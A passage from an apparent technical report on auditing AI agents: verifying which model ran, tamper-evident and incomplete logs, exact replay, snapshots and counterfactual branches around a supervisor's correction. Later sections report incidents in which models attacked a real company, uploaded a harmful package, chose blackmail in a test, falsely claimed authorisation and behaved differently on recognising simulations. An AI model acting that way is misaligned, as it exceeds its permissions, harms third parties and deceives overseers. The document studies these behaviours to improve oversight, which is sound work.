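| Activation-DiFR, which compares compressed internal numbers | AUC above 0.999 for a 4-bit copy with as few as 2 tokens | Under 1 byte per token on matching hardware, up to 30 on different hardware | Model weights and stored fingerprints |
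| zkLLM, a mathematical proof that keeps the weights secret | Proof rather than statistics | Over 13 minutes of proving per token for a model with 13 billion parameters | A proof from the provider |
| Model equality testing, which compares samples of output | For half of the changes tested, detection at least 77.4% of the time | About ten samples per prompt | Samples from the original model |

TOPLOC's perfect score calls for some caution because Karvonen and colleagues report that its single pass mark misses minor changes such as compression. Ong and colleagues themselves found only a small margin for one common compressed format.

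The wholesaler could use few of these methods if its agent ran on a closed model, whose weights only the provider has. *From Models to Services* (2026) identifies model equality testing as the only method in its survey that a customer can run alone. For a closed model, this test can show only that the service has changed since earlier samples. Mathematical proofs would solve this problem, but proving a 2,000-token answer at zkLLM's speed would take about 18 days.

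Newer proposals aim to make such proofs practical. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) checks a sample of the model's layers, but warns that a proof about a standardised rerun is not evidence that the original run took place. *FlashProve-Next* is meant for closed models and proofs that anyone can check on an ordinary computer. It too would show only that the provider has a valid calculation for the answer, not when the provider made it. Cheating would save no money, because a late calculation costs at least as much as an honest one, but a provider hiding an incident might be willing to pay for a second run if it held the only copy of the original output.

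### Unchanged does not mean complete or true

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding scaffold aider, then made aider leave out a model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in another 14. The chain passed its checks in all 28 runs. It correctly showed that nobody had changed the records after aider wrote them, but the records were already wrong when aider wrote them.

Zhao proves more generally that a log alone can't show that it includes every payment. The agent's log could be identical in two months even if the agent made only the logged payments in the first month and an additional, unlogged payment in the second. Someone who had only the log couldn't tell the two months apart. Signatures and hashes don't help, because they cover only the entries that exist. A single payment that appears in the bank's log but not in the agent's would show that the agent's log is incomplete.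 To show that it is complete, the wholesaler would need an outside record that no payment could bypass.

Even an outside record may not show who acted. In another of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's signed log lists three emails and the mail gateway's log lists four. The fourth may have been sent by the agent or by a person using the same account.

Whole runs can be missing too. The wholesaler could run the agent five times on a difficult invoice and keep only the best run. Every entry would be true, and inference verification would confirm that the stated model produced the outputs. To expose the omission, an outside service could issue a numbered ticket at the start of each run, so that the four missing runs would leave gaps in the numbering.

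### Are there standards for signed agent records?

A digital signature lets anyone with the signer's public key check who signed a record and whether it has changed since. Several proposals for signed or tamper-evident agent records have been submitted as Internet-Drafts to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless renewed. None of the drafts below is a standard.

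The proposal with the most institutional support is the AI Identity Management System (AIMS), which an IETF working group has adopted. According to Zhao, it requires audit records to be tamper-evident. The other proposals are individual submissions. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for recording an agent's identity, actions and outcomes, and *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) covers message exchanges. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent party hold the evidence, because operators can change logs they control.

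*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) combines two existing IETF techniques. One provides evidence about the machine and software that produced a record, and the other prevents anyone from later denying that the record existed. Singh's (2026) protocol is the closest proposal to a log of corrections. It would seal a record of who instructed an agent, what they told it to do, when they did so, and what happened next.

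| Draft | Status in early October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AIMS | Working-group draft, first version from September 2026 |
| Sharif | Individual draft of 29 March, due to expire on 29 September unless renewed |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Individual draft from February, due to expire on 29 August unless renewed |
| Emirdag | Individual draft from April, expires on 15 October unless renewed |
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft, second version of 7 September, runs to 11 March 2027 |
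| Singh | Individual draft from July, runs to 19 January 2027 |

A record could meet the minimum requirements of AIMS and still be useless to the wholesaler's manager. Zhao points out that the seven minimum audit fields in AIMS include the action an agent requested, but not details such as the recipient. The log could therefore show the invoice agent's two drafts as identical payment requests, both tamper-evident, without showing that the account number had changed.

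## Can a run be replayed exactly?

A hash chain can show that nobody changed the log of the invoice run, but the log describes only one run. The supervisor's manager may want to repeat the run to find out whether the agent would make the same mistake again. Stepping through the log gives the same events every time, but running the model again often gives different ones, even with the same input and no random sampling.

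### Playback, recorded tools and live tools

People use "replay" for several procedures that answer different questions. For instance, *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that an agent faces a different test when it queries a live tool whose data has changed than when it receives the tool's saved response.

| Procedure | What runs again | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
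| Playback | Nothing; a reader steps through the recorded events | What happened, as far as the log shows | It can't test anything new |
| Re-execution with recorded tool results | The model, while the scaffold returns the saved results | Whether the model acts the same way on the same information | The agent may make a call that has no saved result |
| Re-execution against live tools | The model and the tools | How the agent handles the task today | The data may have changed, and actions have real effects |

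In playback, the manager sees the agent draft a payment to the wrong account. To find out whether this was a fluke, she can give the model the same register entries ten more times. If it picks the wrong account nine times, the error was not a fluke. But if the model searches the register for "Marsh Packaging" instead of "Marsh", the log has no result for that search. She could use live tools, which would answer any search, but someone may have renamed the two firms since the original run, and the agent could pay Marsh Packaging a second £8,400.

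### Why does the same input give different output?

The same input often gives different outputs because of rounding, even at a temperature of 0, when the software adds no random noise and always picks the token with the highest score.

Computers round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders produced 102 different sums.

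A model adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, and the order of these additions depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Models usually run on GPUs, chips with many cores that work in parallel. Each core can do whole sums by itself when there are many requests, but some cores would be idle when there are few, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the parts. The wholesaler can't control how busy its provider's server is, so the server may do the additions in one order during the invoice run and in another when the manager repeats it that evening.

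The differences are tiny and usually have no effect. But if two tokens have nearly the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher. The new token becomes part of the input for every later token, so the rest of the output may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early in a model's reasoning can lead to a different chain of thought, and that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the output.

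Thinking Machines Lab argues that the usual calculations in ordinary text generation don't depend on which core finishes first. It therefore rejects the common explanation that outputs vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order. When it repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical. A server that received the same set of requests would also give the same answers, but no single customer can arrange that.

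### 1,000 answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight gave it as "New York City".

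Someone who recorded the most common answer would therefore have had only about an 8% chance of getting it again on the next attempt. The difference between Queens and New York City might not matter in a biography, but an agent that typed one instead of the other into a search box could get different results and continue differently.

The remedy is to add numbers in the same order however many requests the server is processing. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three affected types of calculation, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten software was slower. On a smaller model, 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with an improved one.

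### How long can a run stay exact?

If each token has a probability p of differing from the record, a run of n tokens reproduces exactly with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ.

With a 1 in 10,000 chance of divergence at each token, a run of 10,000 tokens reproduces exactly about 37% of the time. A run of 1,000 tokens does so about 90% of the time, and a run of 100,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. Many of the transcripts METR studied were millions of tokens long. For a one-million-token run to have a 99% chance of reproducing exactly, the chance of divergence at each token would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

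The Feynman answers diverged at a much higher rate than 1 in 10,000 per token. An 8% chance of no divergence over 1,000 tokens corresponds to a rate of about 1 in 400 per token. This is only an average, because divergence happens where two tokens are nearly tied. None of the answers diverged in the first 102 tokens.

A divergence may not matter if it comes after the part of the run the investigator is studying. Suppose the invoice agent had written 500 tokens when the supervisor's message reached it. Re-running the model would reproduce all 500 exactly 95% of the time if the chance of divergence at each token were 1 in 10,000, but only 29% of the time if it were 1 in 400. The investigator can avoid this risk by using the recorded output for those 500 tokens and generating new output only from there.

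### Deterministic inference in vLLM and SGLang

vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source programs for running language models on servers. Both now have a deterministic mode based on the remedy described above. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode as beta, though it now works on more hardware. An earlier version of vLLM's page required recent NVIDIA GPUs, while the current one also lists older NVIDIA models and chips from AMD and Intel. The developers have verified the mode on several dozen open models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b. It doesn't yet cover some unusual model sizes when several GPUs share the work.

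Neither vLLM nor SGLang requires a temperature of 0. vLLM's example uses a temperature of 0.7 with a fixed seed. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* also supports random sampling and common time-saving methods, such as reusing calculations for text the server has already processed.

The best available speed comparison, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), puts the slowdown at about 34% for SGLang and 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. The second figure matches the increase from 26 to 42 seconds, so the two percentages probably come from different tests. vLLM warns that its deterministic mode may be slower but doesn't give a number. The wholesaler could accept a slowdown of a third on a few re-executions, but the original run must also use deterministic mode for the re-execution to match it.

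These modes don't guarantee the same output on a different type of GPU or with another software version, so the log should include the GPU type and the software version. Only the server's operator can switch the mode on, so if the wholesaler rents a closed model, it depends on the provider. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that hosted models vary even at temperature 0 and that some current ones may not accept a temperature setting at all. A model on the researchers' own machine, however, replayed exactly when it handled one request at a time with a fixed seed.

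### What else can make a run impossible to repeat?

The provider may have retired the model version. Rerunning the task on a newer version would show how that version handles the invoice, but not whether the old one would repeat the mistake. An incident can also make a model unavailable, as when OpenAI deactivated its research model before METR could query it. The wholesaler can guard against this by using an open model and keeping a copy of its weights.

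A withheld chain of thought is another obstacle. If the model normally receives its earlier reasoning as input, a re-execution from step 3 without that reasoning starts from a different input. Compaction can also change the input. When a model writes the summary, running compaction again may produce a different one, such as one that mentions both Marsh firms when the original mentioned only one. The scaffold therefore has to save the original summary and the text it replaced.

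Websites and databases change too. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, describe an agent that got a normal response from Wikipedia in its original run. When they replayed the run, Wikipedia returned the error code for too many requests. From then on, the agent had different information, so a different result was no longer evidence about the model.

Finally, the machine the agent worked on may be gone. *Returning to Development States* (2026) stopped a coding task partway through and had new agents try to finish it. Starting from the saved code changes alone, they failed in all five attempts, because the code didn't include the contents of a database the task required. Starting from a full snapshot, they succeeded in four of five. In the failed attempt, the snapshot restored the database correctly, but the agent overlooked a remaining step.

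### What must a snapshot hold?

A snapshot needs everything that could affect what happens next. For the invoice run, this would include the following:

| Part of the state | Example in the invoice run | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The invoice, the register's response and the model's output so far | The agent continues with different information |
| Model and settings | Model version, temperature and seed | A different model or different random choices |
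| Files and memory of running programs | The draft open in a payment form | The agent has to begin the draft again |
| State of outside services | The two Marsh entries in the supplier register | The agent searches a register that has since changed |
| Time and random numbers used by tools | The date on the payment, a randomly generated reference | Tools return different results |

Some common methods save only part of this. *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) explains that stopping a Docker container, saving it and restarting it discards whatever was in memory. Descriptions of commercial products also aren't always reliable. E2B is a service that runs agents' tools in the cloud. *TimeTravelContainer* describes its snapshots as covering only files, but another paper, *Planarian*, lists running processes as well. An operator should therefore test what its own snapshots restore before an incident.

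The test has to compare a restored copy with the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script made the decisions, so the model couldn't cause differences. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

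The snapshots had not saved the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Each copy started from the same wrong position, so the copies agreed with each other. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved the position too, every copy matched the original. The final grade was the same every time, so comparing only the grades would have missed the problem.

### When does a replay count as a match?

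Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, by executing the agents' archived code without running a model. One version used the recorded settings, and the other also reset the random numbers before every interaction.

| What had to match | Matches with recorded settings | Matches with random numbers reset |
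|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

With the recorded settings, 59% or 99% of the runs reproduced, depending on the definition. Most of the gap came from messages about when a login expired. Ignoring those messages is reasonable when the code doesn't change, but a live agent might read them and act differently.

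Even the strictest check can miss a difference. In one case, both versions passed all the checks, but one had issued 20 different login tokens (temporary passes that prove an agent has logged in) and the other had issued the same token every time. After a logout, the first version still accepted the original token, but the second refused it. An agent that continued from that point with the original token could have added a playlist in the first version but not in the second.

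### How often should an operator take snapshots?

Frequent snapshots used to be slow because each one copied everything. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves only what has changed since the last snapshot, and does most of this while the agent is waiting for the model. Taking a snapshot after every tool call added 1% to the total time in nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full copies. In 16 software-building tasks, it added under 3%, compared with 59% for full copies. *DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports about 11 milliseconds to save a state and 2 milliseconds on average to return to one.

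At these speeds, taking a snapshot after every tool call is practical for many agents. If the wholesaler can't do that, it should at least take one before each correction takes effect and before any compaction or rollback. In the invoice run, the scaffold held the supervisor's message for five seconds before adding it to the context, which would have been more than enough time for a snapshot. An emergency stop shouldn't have to wait for a snapshot, but if the scaffold has taken one after every call, the operator loses at most the work since the last call.

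Outside services are harder to save because they belong to someone else. Planarian records how to undo each change and rejects requests it can't undo. Its prototype does this for databases by keeping the original rows, and assumes nobody else changes the same data in the meantime. The wholesaler can't undo a bank payment this way, so it would need a simulated payment system to re-execute the run.

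Planarian is also meant to help agents recover from mistakes. When it returns files and databases to an earlier state, it leaves the agent's context unchanged so that the agent can learn from its failed attempt. This makes it less suitable for investigations. After such a restore, an invoice agent would still have the supervisor's advice in its context, so an investigator would have to restore the old context as well to repeat the original run.

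### How well do record-and-replay systems work?

SymTrace, the system built by Luan and colleagues, records every response from the model and the tools. During a replay, it checks that each request matches the recorded one and returns the saved response. If a request doesn't match, the replay stops. The investigator chooses the point after which the model and tools run live.

The researchers tested it on 536 failed runs of systems in which several agents worked together on web tasks. The part before the chosen point always matched the record. The original failure recurred in 80.8% of attempts, compared with 68.0% when they reran the whole task. It recurred in all three attempts for 52.4% of the runs, compared with 41.4% with full reruns. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. A check of 72 of its judgements found five errors, all missed matches.

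The advantage was larger when SymTrace could reuse more of the original run. It was about 10 percentage points when only two or three recorded steps came before the chosen point, as in most of the runs, and about 26 points when at least nine did. Full reruns were unreliable for successful runs too. The researchers repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 attempts failed. A developer who changes a prompt, reruns a task once and gets a different result has therefore learned very little about the change.

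*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) uses recordings to test new code. In one example, an agent receives a request to sell about $1,000 of shares and instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Chronicle can replay the model's original decision and run a new version of the trading tool live to check whether a spending limit would have blocked the sale. It does the same with five other incidents.

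Recording with Chronicle added 23 microseconds per step, and full replay gave the same result in 20 repetitions. These are good results for the recording software, but they don't show that a real model would repeat its answers, because Chawla and Koul used simulated models whose responses were fixed. Chronicle detects when a replay calls a tool too many or too few times, but not when it makes the right number of calls in the wrong order. It also can't reproduce anything the developer forgot to record, such as a tool's use of the current time.

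Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no earlier method that reported how often its restored runs matched the original. They recommend publishing this rate before drawing conclusions from a replay. For hosted models, where an exact match may be impossible, they suggest comparing how often each result occurs over many runs. This comparison is less useful for a single past incident. If the invoice agent opens its draft for review in 180 of 200 re-executions, its behaviour at entry 7 was probably typical. If it does so in only three, either the original behaviour was rare or the snapshot is missing something, and the manager can't determine which from the re-executions alone.

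## How can one find out what the system would have done without the correction?

If the manager restarts the invoice run from a snapshot and leaves out the supervisor's message, she creates a branch, which is a re-execution with one change from the original run. The result of a single branch may be due to chance, so she needs many re-executions without the message and as many with it for comparison.

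### Eighty branches of the invoice run

The scaffold added the message to the context at 10:02:26, so the wholesaler needs a snapshot from just before then. At that point, the agent had drafted a payment to the wrong account and opened the draft to review it. The wholesaler restores this state 80 times. In 40 branches, the scaffold adds "check the account number" to the context, as it did in the original run, and in the other 40 it adds nothing. The model version, settings, system prompt and supplier register stay the same, and a simulated payment system replaces the bank. Apart from the message, only the random seeds differ, so that the branches aren't copies of each other.

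The wholesaler should decide what counts as a failure before it sees any results. Here, a branch fails if the agent sends the money to Marsh Packing. It also needs a rule for branches in which the agent asks the supervisor a question, because she isn't there to answer. Suppose these are the results:

| | Wrong account | Right account | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 branches without the message | 26 | 14 | 65% |
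| 40 branches with the message | 4 | 36 | 10% |

The message lowers the failure rate by 55 percentage points. If p₀ is the failure rate without the message, p₁ the rate with it and n the number of branches in each group, the standard 95% interval for the difference is

(p₀ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n).

This gives 0.55 ± 0.17, or about 38 to 72 points. The message clearly helped, but the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

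The group with the message is necessary because the original run was only one run, and it ended well. If the manager had compared the 65% with that single success, she would have thought the message removed every failure, when one branch in ten failed despite it.

The branches also help her interpret entry 7 of the log, where the agent planned to review its draft. Without the correction, the agent paid the right account in 14 of 40 branches, so its review seems to catch this mistake only about a third of the time.

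### How many branches are enough?

Even if none of the 40 branches with the message had failed, the true failure rate could still be about 7%. If each branch fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in 40 is (1 − p)⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 7.2%. For n branches without a failure, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so the wholesaler would need about 300 such branches to bring it down to 1%.

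Detecting small effects also requires many branches. For a difference like the one Meta measured for its guard (18.6% against 15.1%), even with nearly 900 branches in each group, the confidence interval would only just exclude zero.

Running eighty branches of one run tells the wholesaler a lot about that run but little about the agent's work in general. To find out how often the agent would fail without a supervisor, the wholesaler should spread its branches over all 60 corrected runs of the month. Even one branch per run, without the correction, would help a lot. If 33 of the 60 failed, the estimated failure rate for the 1,000 invoices would be (10 + 33)/1,000, or 4.3%, with an interval of about 3.5% to 5.1%. From the log alone, the wholesaler could only tell that the rate was between 1.0% and 7.0%.

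### Did the message prevent this particular mistake?

Branches measure what the system tends to do without the correction, but the supervisor may want to know whether her correction saved the wholesaler £8,400 that morning. The branches can put limits on the probability that it did.

Suppose we made 100 runs from the snapshot, each with its own random draws. At the rates above, 65 would fail without the message and 10 would fail with it. The original run is one of the 90 that succeed with the message. If the 10 that fail with the message would also have failed without it, then 55 of the 90 succeed only because of the message. If those 10 would all have succeeded without it, then 65 of the 90 succeed only because of the message. The chance that she prevented a wrong payment is therefore between 61% and 72%.

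Running more branches would make the 65 and the 10 more precise, but the conclusion would still be only probable unless the agent always failed without the message.

### Waymo's simulated collisions

Companies that test driverless cars had this problem before AI agents were common. A trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes over if something looks dangerous. When the operator brakes and there is no crash, the record doesn't show whether the car would have crashed without the intervention.

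*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with operators who could take over, along with 65,000 miles with nobody behind the wheel. Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operators hadn't taken over. It counted 47 collisions or lighter contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse without the takeover. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag happened only in simulation, so a list of real accidents would have left out most of the worst ones.

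In the simulation, 27 takeovers led to contact. These were less than 0.1% of all takeovers, so there must have been at least 27,000 in total. Most were probably routine, so it would have been wrong to count every takeover as a failure of the car.

Waymo started each simulation with the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data, and let the driving software continue for a few seconds. It then checked whether the simulated car overlapped with the recorded positions of other road users. An overlap didn't always mean that the cars would have collided in reality. Suppose a car slows for a pedestrian, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds up again. In the simulation, the car keeps slowing, and the vehicle behind hits it because that vehicle repeats its recorded movements, and its real driver had no reason to brake. In such cases, Waymo replaced the other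 driver's recorded movements with a model of how people brake and swerve.

This model gave one fixed response to each situation, so Waymo got a yes or no for each takeover instead of a rate. Real drivers vary, and some don't react at all. In one simulated crash, Waymo assumed that a driver going the wrong way was impaired or tired and would have hit the stopped car at 29 miles per hour. This assumption is plausible, but a different one might have removed the crash from the count. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened and that the simulations may have missed others. They suggest assigning probabilities to the outcomes, as repeated branches do.

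Waymo deliberately ran the software version each car had been using at the time. A newer version would have performed better partly because its developers had learned from those same takeovers. The wholesaler should likewise run its branches on the old model, especially if it has since trained a new one on corrected transcripts.

The method suits cars because a collision usually happens or is avoided within a few seconds. An agent may work for hours after a correction, and each reply from a simulated tool can take the branch further from what would really have happened. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes using test tracks to check the simulator's assumptions, for example about hard braking. The wholesaler can check its simulation more cheaply by re-executing the 60 corrected runs with their corrections, since it knows how those runs really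 ended. If the results are very different from the real ones, something is wrong with the simulation.

### Can a reader find the decisive step without branches?

Branches take time and computing power, so developers often just read the log and look for the step where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well language models do this. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

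Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The labels are a more lasting problem, because whether an error is decisive depends on how a run that never took place would have gone, and the experts had to judge this by reading logs. They spent more than 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of these cases and found the labels doubtful in 14. In nine of the 14, the agents had tried several approaches, each with its own possible error. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the other 15 cases but only 7% of the doubtful ones. Its low score on the doubtful cases may be due more to the labels than to GPT-5.

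The DoVer system tests guesses about which step made a run fail by altering the run. A language model reads a failed run, identifies the step it suspects and rewrites the plan or instruction at that point. The agents then continue from a saved state, three times for each edit. The published Who&When logs contained only the agents' messages, which weren't enough to restart a run, so the researchers had to run the tasks again and save the state at every step.

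The edits led to success in about 18% to 28% of attempts on web and general-assistant tasks, and 49% on maths problems. A guess counted as validated if at least two of the three runs succeeded, and as refuted if the agents followed the edit but made little progress. On the web and assistant tasks, 29% to 67% of the guesses remained inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edit. In one case, an agent couldn't follow an instruction to jump to the bottom of a web page because it had no tool for that. A correction can fail in the same way, so the record should show whether the agent could follow it.

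The success rates may make the edits look more useful than they were. Ma and colleagues compared the edited runs with the original failure, not with unedited runs from the same saved state, some of which might also have succeeded. The invoice agent pays the right account in 35% of branches without any message. If someone tested a useless edit in three of its branches, at least two would succeed about 28% of the time, which would be enough to count the guess behind the edit as validated.

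### Testing a line of reasoning

Branches can also show whether a sentence in the chain of thought affected the outcome. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four models in a test scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail. For each sentence of the reasoning, they generated 100 continuations from that point. Removing sentences about the model's own survival, which looked like a motive, hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

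To measure this, the researchers had to prevent the removed idea from coming back, because models often wrote a similar sentence later. The wholesaler could have the same difficulty with entry 7. If it removes "Review, then send" from the agent's reasoning and the agent still reviews the draft, the agent may have written the same plan again one step later, so the branch wouldn't show that the plan was unimportant.

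Macar and colleagues also tried adding sentences meant to discourage blackmail. Sentences written by hand or copied from another context had small, unstable effects. Sentences the model had produced from the same point had larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. An experiment that inserts an invented thought can therefore underestimate how much the reasoning matters. The 80 branches of the invoice run avoid this problem because one group uses the supervisor's actual message and the other needs no invented text.

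### Re-running Anthropic's incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published re-runs of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. It restarted the models from chosen points in the transcripts, with and without changes, and measured how often they carried on. For re-runs of more than one step, another Claude model simulated the tools' replies.

The internal research model had ended its attack after it recognised a real company. When Anthropic restarted it from that point and let it take up to 10 more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of the re-runs. It never backed off when Anthropic replaced the real company name with a fictitious one. The real name seems to have contributed to the decision, but the original outcome was unusual. Someone with only the transcript might have concluded that this model reliably stops when it recognises a real target.

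The 5.5% also leaves open whether the model would eventually have stopped. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every 10 actions, it would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, for example because it kept relying on the same mistaken conclusion, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

The model backed off every time its reasoning included an added statement that the situation was real. Adding a neutral statement raised the rate of backing off from 5.5% to 14%, so merely inserting text may have some effect. The wholesaler could check for this with a third group of 40 branches, in which the supervisor types something without advice, such as "thanks".

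Anthropic also tested a correction on Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a harmful software package. The company inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope, and varied the gap between that message and the next action.

| Model turns since the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

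The comparison with no reminder is good evidence that the reminder works. The effect also seems to wear off quickly, but I'm less sure about that, because the turns after the reminder probably came from the original transcript, in which nobody had given one. If so, the model was given a history in which it had apparently ignored the reminder. That history would rarely occur in a real run, because a model that received the reminder would usually have stopped at once.

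### OpenAI's test after the July incident

OpenAI built an evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that this rate can drop more than 100-fold when the model runs with the production scaffold and system prompt. One passage of its report refers to ChatGPT's scaffold, while another gives a similar result for Codex, the company's coding agent, and describes the experiments as preliminary.

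This is encouraging, but it doesn't show what the agents would have done in July, because the evaluation is a new test rather than a branch from a saved state of the incident. The scaffold and the system prompt also changed together, so either could explain most of the improvement. OpenAI gives the size of the drop but not the number of runs. If a model compromised infrastructure in half of its runs before the change, a 100-fold drop would bring the rate to 0.5%. OpenAI would need about 600 runs with no compromises to rule out a higher rate.

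OpenAI also ran its automated reviewer on recorded runs from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Because the runs had already happened, this test can't show how the agents would have responded to a block. Anthropic's own guard would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions. To see how the models respond to a block, Anthropic also let a limited number of re-runs continue after one. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which the guard blocked again, while the older Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target.

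### Do simulated tools change the result?

If the agent can tell that the payment system is simulated, perhaps from an impossible reference number, it may behave differently than it would with a real bank.

Anthropic had this problem when it recreated its incidents in full simulations. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. But in every harmful run, the model had correctly concluded that at least part of the situation was fake. The rates might be lower if the systems had seemed completely real. A simulation can also lower the rates, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

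The difference between two groups of branches is usually more reliable than either failure rate alone, because both groups use the same simulated tools. But the errors those tools introduce might not cancel out completely. An agent that believes the payment system is a test might ignore its own doubts about the account number but still obey a supervisor, which would make the supervisor's message look more important than it was.

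The manager should therefore count the branches in which the agent mentions a test. She shouldn't simply discard them, because the branches in which the agent notices the simulation may also be the ones in which it is more careful.

### What if the snapshot comes too late?

If the wholesaler's only snapshot was taken after the supervisor's message, it still contains the message's effects, which can be hard to see. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. They selected cases in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint in its reasoning, then removed the hint and had the model continue from part of that reasoning. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. A supervisor's advice could likewise keep influencing an agent through its own earlier steps, even if none of them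 mentions the advice.

A snapshot from before the message can also be too late for some questions. All 80 branches begin with the wrong draft already saved, so they show how often the agent would miss the mistake but not how often it makes it in the first place. To estimate that, the wholesaler has to start branches from the arrival of the invoice. If the agent made the wrong draft in 8 of 40 such branches (20%) and then missed 65% of its wrong drafts, it would send about 13% of these payments to the wrong account.

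Anthropic notes that its re-runs didn't repeat the whole task, so the models may have misbehaved partly because the context already contained harmful actions.

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face would be especially hard to branch because they influenced each other. To find out what would have happened if so many runs hadn't ended on 12 July, OpenAI would need a snapshot of about 1,200 agents and their message board, and a convincing simulation of Hugging Face. Forty branches would involve 48,000 agent runs but provide only 40 observations of the group, since the agents within a branch aren't independent.

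## Can the system's own account of its behaviour be used as evidence?

Asking the agent is much easier than branching, which requires a snapshot, a simulated bank and dozens of re-executions. The supervisor's manager could open the finished invoice run, type "Would you have caught the wrong account on your own?" and get a fluent answer within seconds.

The manager already has better evidence in entry 7 of the log, where the model wrote "Draft saved. Review, then send". At that point nothing in its input pointed to a mistake. By the time she asks her question, the input also contains the supervisor's message, the second search of the register and the changed draft, which together show what the mistake was and how the agent fixed it. Her question also reveals what she is worried about. A model that had played no part in the run could read the transcript and answer "Yes, my review would have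 caught it". The manager could test this by giving the transcript to a different model and asking it the same question. If the two answers agree, the agent has probably told her little that she couldn't have got from the transcript.

### Answers that depend on the question

When Anthropic investigated its incidents, it cut the transcripts off at chosen points, inserted a question from a human and sampled the model's replies. Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company, answered in 75% of samples that it had authorisation to access the system. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's production system, the model answered in every sample that it had no permission.

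The second question pointed out the problem, as a correction does. The concession is therefore evidence that Opus 4.7 can recognise the problem once someone points to it, but not that it had recognised it during the attack. Someone who saw only the second answers might conclude that the model had known better all along, while someone who saw only the first might conclude that it honestly believed it had permission.

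Leading questions don't always get a model to admit bias. The researchers told the internal research model that it had explained away signs that it was on the real internet, and asked whether that was biased. The model conceded at least some bias in every answer, and conceded it fully in 60% of them. Mythos 5 admitted bias in only about 23% of its answers when the researchers asked just after it had committed to uploading its harmful package.

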